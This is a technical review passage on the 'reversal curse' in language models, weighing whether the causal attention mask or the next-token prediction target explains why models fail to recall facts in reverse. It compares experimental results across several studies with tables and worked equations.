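Every model in this table had a causal mask and a next-token objective, yet reverse accuracy ranges from 0% to 100%. In ordinary training, the model never predicted A with B in its context. Reversing the words put B before A, but it also reversed the words within each name, which mattered more for longer names. Word reversal worked surprisingly well for two-word names, given that Kitouni and colleagues found no benefit from reversing tokens. The pairs stated in both orders may have taught the model to restore the word order of short names.

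The same pattern appeared when Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters on the invented people. At recalling names from descriptions, the model scored 0% after ordinary training, 89.7% after training that kept names intact, and 99.0% after training with random segments of up to 25 tokens. At recalling descriptions from names, it scored 4.0%, 6.0% and 70.0%. Keeping names intact doesn't keep descriptions intact, so only the long random segments helped much with descriptions. In a smaller model, cutting the maximum segment length from 25 tokens to 5 reduced the score on descriptions from 70.7% to 10.7%.

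Pan and colleagues used the version with intact names as a baseline and got much worse results. Llama with 8 billion parameters scored only 12.5% when asked for names from descriptions. They seem to have given it a single wording of each fact, while the original dataset has thirty, and this is the most likely reason for the difference. The result suggests that reverse training needs varied wording more than the blanked copy does.

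Training on reversed text also has a weakness that training with random blanks avoids. In a set of invented biographies that begin with the person's name, reversal puts the name after all the other details. Models trained this way gave the full name in 97.8% to 99.8% of cases when the question listed every detail, but in at most 0.1% when it gave only the birth date. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the model associates the name with all the details jointly. On a similar task, models trained with Kitouni and colleagues' random blanking reached 68% accuracy from the birth date alone, presumably because the training sometimes hid most of the other details. For a model to recall A from B, B has to come before A in training, and the context in which the model learns to predict A has to resemble the question.

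The method has had less effect on recall of real facts. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on both ordinary and reversed text. Most of the reversed text had its words in reverse order, but 5% of it kept names intact. Given a parent's name, the model correctly named their celebrity child in 3.6% of cases, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on ordinary text with the same amount of computation.

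### Any-order training, a test nobody has run on recall

A cleaner comparison would give two models the same pairs of context and target and change only the attention. The tools for this exist. In *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025) built a GPT-style model that reads and predicts the tokens of a text in a random order. Its causal mask follows the shuffled order, so A can attend to B whenever the shuffle puts B first. The model also receives the original position of the token it must predict next, since the shuffled text doesn't make this obvious. Averaged over all orders, its objective is equivalent to that of a masked diffusion model with two-way attention.

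Xue and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on speed and on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each token, where lower is better. They didn't test reversal, and they say they evaluated no downstream tasks. Kitouni and colleagues' permutation training is the most similar method that anyone has tested on reverse queries, and it succeeded on made-up symbols.

The perplexities do suggest that two-way attention has some advantage of its own. On one set of Wikipedia text, predicted in random orders, the causal model had a perplexity of 33.7, compared with 30.0 for the better of two models with two-way attention. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the causal model's sensitivity to the order in which it reads the context. A model with two-way attention treats "Journey, directed" and "directed, Journey" as the same evidence, provided each word keeps its position label,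 while the causal model has to learn both cases. When they averaged the causal model's predictions over 64 orders of the context, its perplexity fell to 30.2, nearly closing the gap. These models had about 350 million parameters, and the causal one also trained on an extra 10% of text in normal order. It is unknown whether the advantage carries over to fact recall.

### Attention and target in one table

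The scores below are Coda-Forno and colleagues' reverse accuracies on Simple Reversal, Nonsense and Celebrity, in that order. The columns show whether the model ever had to predict A when B was visible and A was hidden.

| | A is a target given B | A is never a target given B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | 99.5%, 16.7%, 45.0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Two-way attention | 100%, 60.2%, 86.4% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

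Under either kind of attention, the prediction target determines whether the models show any reverse recall. Changing the attention has no effect in the right-hand column, and it has an effect in the left-hand column only on the two datasets where the models themselves were different.

The other studies fit into the same table. Pan and colleagues' 94.9% for Llama belongs in the upper left, and their 91.3% for LLaDA belongs in the lower left. Golovneva and colleagues' 99.0% also belongs in the upper left. Ordinary next-token training on one-way facts, which has repeatedly scored zero, belongs in the upper right. The lower right has the least evidence, a single study with fairly small models. It is also the only cell where the mask-alone claim predicts success and the ordering claim predicts failure.

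### The defender's reply

A defender of the masking argument has a good answer to the successes of causal models, since each depends on putting B before A. The blanked copy places the film before the second mention of Daphne Barrington, and reversed text also puts the film before her name. According to the masking argument, a model can't learn the reverse direction unless the position that predicts A can attend to B, and the researchers rearranged the text so that it could. On this view, their results are little evidence against the argument.

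Pan and colleagues explain their method in much the same way. They say the blanked copy lets the model read "future" tokens before it predicts the earlier ones, and paraphrases help only if they put the later information first. Their control with random tokens also supports the masking explanation, because the model still had to predict A but learned no reverse association when it could not see B.

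The reply refutes the view that the mask is irrelevant. It preserves the claim that the mask and next-token prediction together cause one-way fact recall, and all of these experiments are compatible with that claim.

The reply doesn't support the claim that the mask alone explains one-way recall, because in two of the experiments A's position could attend to B and the model still learned nothing in reverse. One experiment used a model with two-way attention that was never trained to restore A. The other used a causal model that first read a complete copy of the text, so B came well before the second A. If the only obstacle had been that A couldn't attend to B, both models should have shown some reverse recall.

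Every side accepts that access to B is necessary, even if it isn't sufficient. The ordering claim includes this too, so a defender of the joint claim can't rely on it alone. The joint claim adds something only if two-way attention improves reverse recall when the targets are the same. The closest comparisons are one fact in 200 on Simple Reversal and LLaDA's mostly lower scores against Llama. In the experiment on which tokens to blank, two-way attention needed more supervision than the causal mask did. The only measured advantage with matched objectives is a small one in Xue and colleagues' perplexities, which concern ordinary text.

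## Causal models that learn to reverse

The causal models discussed so far that answered reverse queries all had training text with B before A, so a defender of the masking argument can attribute their success to that order. A harder test trains a causal model on the tested facts in one order only and on other facts in both orders. The mask-alone claim predicts that the model will fail, and so does the joint claim unless the model can generalise from the other facts. GPT-3 failed a version of this test, but some much smaller causal models pass it.

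### One vector per entity

The clearest successes come from *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, which Boshi Wang and Huan Sun presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They trained GPT-2-style decoders on three-token facts, each made up of an entity, a relation and a second entity. Each entity was a single token with its own learnable vector, so the models never had to read or write a name. The facts used six relations and their inverses, all one-to-one, so every query had exactly one right answer.

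Wang and Sun divided the entities into two groups, with no facts linking one group to the other. For the larger group, the training data included every fact in both directions. For the smaller group, it included each fact in only one direction, chosen at random, and the researchers tested the other direction. The only prediction target was the second entity of each fact.

Some of the zero scores in other studies may have occurred because the model learned not to produce names that were never targets. The random choice of direction avoids this problem here, because each entity took part in at least six facts and nearly all entities were therefore targets at least once.

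The results are mean reciprocal ranks. For each query, the model ranks all the candidates by probability, and the score is one divided by the rank of the right answer. These scores are then averaged over the queries. A model that always ranks the right answer first scores 1, and one that always ranks it second scores 0.5. Guessing among 4,000 entities scores about 0.002. The columns give the number of entities in the larger group.

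| Layers | 2,500 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.947 | 0.964 |
| 6 | 0.890 | 0.858 | 0.951 | 0.861 |
| 12 | 0.810 | 0.878 | 0.951 | 0.960 |
| 18 | 0.823 | 0.850 | 0.944 | 0.975 |

These scores overstate accuracy because a wrong first choice still earns up to half a point. Even so, a score of 0.81 means the right answer came first at least 62% of the time, and 0.975 means it did so at least 95% of the time.

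Wang and Sun trained the models for three million steps, evaluated them every 50,000 steps, and reported the best score that any checkpoint reached on the test examples. This inflates the scores slightly, but not enough to make a failing model score 0.8, because each test set contains thousands of facts. It also hides whether a model keeps the ability after acquiring it.

The mask-alone claim is therefore false even for facts that the training text states in only one order. The joint claim still holds as a statement about what the loss trains directly. No term of the loss rewarded these models for producing A from B on the tested facts, but they learned to do so by generalizing from other facts.

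### How a forward step can raise a reverse score

This is less mysterious than it sounds. Suppose that a model has one vector e for each entity and uses it both when the entity is in the question and when it is a candidate answer. Suppose also that each relation is a matrix M, and that the model scores B as the answer to "A r" like this:

$$s(A, r \to B) = e_B^{\top} M_r\, e_A$$

If the matrix for the inverse relation is the transpose of M (the same numbers with rows and columns exchanged), then the reverse score is

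$$s(B, r^{-1} \to A) = e_A^{\top} M_r^{\top} e_B = e_B^{\top} M_r\, e_A$$

The two scores are the same number, and any gradient step that raises one must raise the other.

For example, let Daphne Barrington's vector be (1, 2) and her film's vector (3, 1), and let M have a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere. The forward and reverse scores are then both 3 × 2 = 6. With M held fixed, a step of size 0.1 that raises the forward score moves her vector to (1, 2.3) and the film's to (3.2, 1), so both scores rise to 7.36.

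To answer the reverse query, the model must also score the right director above the others, and the same equality ensures this. Training on another director's film lowers the score of *A Journey Through Time* as an answer for that director, which is also the score of that director as an answer for *A Journey Through Time*.

None of this holds when the input and output vectors are separate, because the two scores depend on different vectors, as in Neel Nanda's one-way look-up table.

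Wang and Sun don't state whether their single-token models share the two vectors. They describe the loss as running "over embeddings of all concepts", and GPT-2, whose architecture they used, shares them, so the models probably did too. Training the same models with separate vectors would show whether sharing them matters, but Wang and Sun report that comparison only for entities with names.

Some direct evidence supports the transpose. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer causal decoders from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, the training text included all eight relations, such as husband and sister. For the other half, it left out who was whose father or mother, and the researchers tested the models on these missing facts.

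All 27 models learned their training facts perfectly, but their accuracy on the missing facts depended on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so penalises solutions that need large weights. With low weight decay, every model failed on the missing facts. With higher weight decay, some reached near-perfect accuracy, while others, trained identically from a different random start, still failed.

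Kim and colleagues then fitted a matrix to each relation, using the models' internal vectors for pairs of relatives. In a model that had learned to reverse, the matrices from the middle layers identified the right relative more than 95% of the time, against a chance rate of one third. The transpose of the "husband" matrix also worked as a "wife" matrix. Neither result held in a model that had failed to learn to reverse.

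They also edited individual facts, such as giving a woman a different husband. In the successful models, related facts changed too, including whose wife she was. In the failing models, the edit succeeded but almost no related facts changed, as with the one-way edits in GPT models. This suggests that a causal model can keep something like a shared record of a fact, though ordinary training seldom produces one.

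The family data are a weaker test of unseen reversals. Each family's facts formed one document, which the models saw in 1,000 shuffled orders. A father's name could therefore open a sentence after his child's name had already appeared, and the model had to predict it there. This puts B before A in the training text, although predicting the father's name in that position isn't the same as answering who the child's father is.

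### What happens when entities have names

Wang and Sun next gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. The facts were otherwise of the same kind, the larger group had 50,000 entities, and the models still had a causal mask. Reverse accuracy fell to 0.0%, regardless of the model's depth or whether it shared its input and output vectors.

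The single-token models had scored about 0.95 on a dataset of this size. Since the mask and the order of the facts were the same in both experiments, neither can explain the drop.

Shared token vectors no longer help because the model has to share a representation of a person, and no token stands for a person. When "Daphne Barrington" appears in a question, the lower layers combine two tokens into one internal vector for her. When she is the answer, the upper layers have to produce "Daphne", whose output vector is also used for nine other people. Wang and Sun call the failure to connect these two representations "inconsistency".

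They see it as a case of the binding problem, an old question in neuroscience and cognitive science about how a brain or network combines scattered information into one representation of a thing. A person who reads about the host of the 2024 Olympics in one place and the centre of the French Revolution in another connects both to Paris. On this account, a transformer doesn't reliably make that connection.

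The second cause they propose is entanglement. A model can't update its internal vector for a person directly. It can only change the weights that compute the vector from the name, and other names use the same weights. Let a and b be the vectors for two people, and let α and β be the patterns of activity that their names produce in the layer just below. A gradient step then changes a by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha^{\top}\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

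The first term is the change needed for a. The second is the change needed for b, which also appears here because the patterns overlap. If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), the second term has half the weight of the first. Facts about two people with similar names would therefore interfere with each other, and in a deep model the distortion builds up from layer to layer.

To test the first conjecture, Wang and Sun built a model in which the two representations have to agree. It follows the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), Yann LeCun's 2022 design in which a network predicts an internal representation instead of the raw input. A recognition module turns each name into a vector. A semantic module reads the subject and the relation and predicts the recognition module's vector for the object. Training pushes the prediction closer to that vector than to the vectors of the other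 entities in the batch. The same recognition module supplies the vector for Daphne Barrington whether her name is in the question or is the answer.

The table shows the mean reciprocal rank on unseen reversals for names of two tokens, averaged over three runs.

| Semantic layers per recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
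| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

The smallest model, with two layers, does nearly as well as models that did not have to process names. The largest, with 21 layers, does far worse, as expected if entanglement accumulates with depth. When the number of entities sharing a token was raised from 10 to 20, some of the deeper models scored close to zero.

Wang and Sun then replaced part of the recognition module with a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units respond to any one name, so the representations of different names hardly overlap. This improved the results considerably, while widening the ordinary layers helped only a little, even when they had about as many parameters as the memory layer. Adding a memory layer to a standard next-token model didn't help, which suggests that inconsistency is the bigger obstacle and that entanglement matters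 only once the inconsistency is gone.

These experiments are good evidence that a common representation makes reversal learnable without two-way attention, but weaker evidence about why GPT-3 fails. The JEPA model is also trained to pick out vectors instead of predicting tokens, and it has to be given the position where each name ends. Wang and Sun acknowledge that the design relies heavily on such prior knowledge and suits only this task.

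### Training on statements that say nothing new

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Xutao Ma, Yixiao Huang and colleagues tried to teach a next-token model to connect the two representations through its training text alone. Their identity bridge is a set of statements that map an entity to itself, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". These statements contain no information about who is married to whom, but they make the model produce Bob's name just after reading it.

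The theory concerns a one-layer transformer in which each entity is one token and attention is fixed, so that the subject and the relation always have equal weight. For a single couple, the weights that matter form a table of four numbers:

| | Alice in the question | Bob in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Alice as the answer | identity | reverse |
| Bob as the answer | forward | identity |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires the forward entry to be large but doesn't constrain the reverse entry, whose value depends on which of the many possible solutions gradient descent finds. Under the theory's assumptions, it finds the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be smaller for tables whose rows repeat each other.

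With the other couples left out for simplicity and x for the reverse entry, the two cases are

$$\left\lVert \begin{matrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{matrix} \right\rVert_* = 1 + |x|, \qquad \left\lVert \begin{matrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{matrix} \right\rVert_* = \begin{cases} \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24 & \text{at } x = 0 \\ 2 & \text{at } x = 1 \end{cases}$$

On the left, with forward facts alone, the norm is smallest when x is zero. The model then gives every possible wife the same score. On the right, the identity statements have filled in the diagonal, and the norm is smallest when x is 1. The model fills in the reverse entry because a table with two equal rows has a smaller norm than one with a zero there.

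Bob's name in the question now contributes equally to the scores of Alice and Bob, so the relation determines which is higher. Ma and colleagues assume that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband". Forward training makes "husband" raise the scores of all the husbands, so "wife" lowers them, and Alice scores higher than Bob. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because it gives the model the knowledge that the two relations are inverses. Ma and colleagues justify it by the regular directions that relations tend to have among word vectors, and treat it as something that pretraining would supply.

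They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 randomly matched couples. Adding the plain identity statements to the forward facts left reverse accuracy at zero. What worked was a different wording for the wives:

| Question in training | Answer | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob | 6 |
| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice | 1 |
| The name of Bob is? | Bob | 1 |

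After this training, the model answered about half of the questions of the form "The wife of Bob is?" and did about as well on questions about parents and children.

The second row does not state the reverse fact, because Bob's name is absent and the model can answer by copying "Alice" from the question. The model is never trained to predict "Alice" from a context that contains "Bob". Ma and colleagues kept the examples for each couple in the same batch, but a batch only combines gradients and doesn't let one example attend to another.

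Still, the second row is more than an identity statement. It uses the word "wife", which the forward facts don't, and trains the model to produce Alice as the wife of a man described as "Alice's husband". The first row teaches the model that this man is called Bob, so the model only has to carry "wife" over from the description to the name. That still requires generalisation, but it is a shorter step than going from "Alice's husband is Bob" to "Bob's wife is Alice" unaided. The failure of the plain identity statements supports this reading. They also make Alice a target, so the gain can't come simply from making the wives' names available as answers.

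Copying is also the method's main weakness. Within a few steps the model learned to answer "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob", and this answer competed with the right one for the rest of training. Average accuracy ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the weight decay setting.

Names affected accuracy here as well. It was close to 100% when each person's name was a number that formed a single token, about 50% for two-token names, and 10% for three-token names. Wang and Sun found an effect in the same direction in a pretrained model with a causal mask throughout. The binding account predicts that longer names are harder to reverse, while the masking argument gives no reason to expect this.

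### Multiple choice and the habit of starting from names

Causal models also appear to reverse facts when answering multiple-choice questions. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Lin, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on facts about the people Berglund and colleagues invented, then tested them with multiple-choice and open questions. The results below are for Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters. Each multiple-choice question had four options, so guessing scores 25%. The score for open questions is the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced.

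| Training text | The question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | name | 95.6% | 66.8% |
| Name first | description | 2.2% | 70.3% |
| Description first | name | 5.7% | 25.5% |
| Description first | description | 91.0% | 27.8% |

On open questions, the models show the usual reversal curse. On multiple choice, scores depend mainly on whether the person's name came first in the training text, and hardly at all on the direction of the question. Across all six models, scores ranged from 64.8% to 78.3% for people whose names came first, and from 22.3% to 31.4% for the others.

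The strangest result is in the last row, where the model could name the composer of a certain symphony when asked directly but couldn't pick the same name from a list of four.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to a "thinking bias", in which models start from the names in a question and try to recall facts about them, even when starting from the description would work. When they asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option, the fact began with a name in 70.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of question. In one example, the model confidently stated that the wrong man had composed the symphony and then chose him. A measure of which words in the prompt most affected the answer also pointed to the names, particularly in the middle and later layers.

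The bias was hard to remove. Training for 20 passes over the data instead of 3 left the scores at chance, and adding worked multiple-choice examples helped only with the people who appeared in them.

Lin and colleagues conclude that models can generalise to "B is A" when both A and B are in the prompt, and that the reversal curse is a deficiency of backward recall. But the models could succeed by recalling forward from each listed name, as in Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice test, and Lin and colleagues' own evidence suggests that they do. If training on "the composer of the symphony is Uriah Hawthorne" had also stored a usable link from his name to the symphony, the list should have helped there too, but it didn't. These results are therefore better evidence for one-way storage than against it.

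A pretrained model makes better use of a one-way fact when the data states the fact starting from the kind of entity that the model tends to start from. The causal mask treats names and descriptions alike, so it can't be the source of that preference. Lin and colleagues don't identify the source, and they made only preliminary tests of two candidates, the pretraining text and the length of the descriptions.

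### The conflict with Simple Reversal

Wang and Sun's success is hard to reconcile with Simple Reversal, where next-token models stayed near 0% even though the training data gave almost all facts in both directions. Both experiments trained small causal transformers from scratch on invented three-token facts.

| | Coda-Forno and colleagues | Wang and Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Entities in total | 1,000 | 4,000 to 160,000 |
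| Relations, each with an inverse | 20 | 6 |
| Facts shown in both directions | 99% | about 63% |
| Tokens per entity | 1 | 1 |
| Text around each fact | up to 5 random tokens on either side | none |
| Tokens that count towards the loss | the whole sequence | the second entity |
| Training length | not stated | 3 million steps |
| Result on unseen reversals | near 0% accuracy | mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.975 |

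Naming can't be the reason, because every entity is a single token in both. The choice of metric can't be the reason either, since a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 guarantees at least 62% accuracy.

The number of entities may contribute, because Wang and Sun's scores mostly rise with it. But their smallest models scored between 0.81 and 0.89, and it would be odd for the ability to disappear entirely when the number of entities falls from 4,000 to 1,000. The number of examples per relation is also similar, since Simple Reversal shows 990 facts in both directions for each relation and Wang and Sun's smallest dataset shows at least 1,250.

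Simple Reversal should be easier than Wang and Sun's test in one respect. Only 200 of its facts lack a reverse, so nearly every entity in those facts also appears in many others that the model has seen in both directions. The entities in Wang and Sun's test never appear in a fact whose reverse is also in the training data.

The length of training is a better candidate. Three million steps, with at least 512 facts in each, would show a model Wang and Sun's smallest dataset tens of thousands of times and the largest a thousand times or more. Kim and colleagues' models were also trained on each family about 20,000 times, counting the shuffled versions, and learned to reverse only with strong weight decay. Small networks sometimes memorise their training data early and generalise much later, as weight decay gradually favours a general rule over storing every fact separately. If that happened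 here, the Simple Reversal models may have been trained too briefly or with too little weight decay. Coda-Forno and colleagues refer to an earlier study for their training set-up, so their paper doesn't show whether this explanation is right.

The random tokens could also matter. A next-token model on Simple Reversal is trained partly to predict noise, and has to find the fact at a different position each time. Wang and Sun's models had neither difficulty. It is also unknown whether the models in each group use the same vectors for input and output, and the transpose argument suggests that this could be decisive.

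No one appears to have tested these explanations against each other. A test would take little compute. It would involve training on Simple Reversal for three million steps, with and without the random tokens and with and without shared vectors, while keeping the causal mask in every run.
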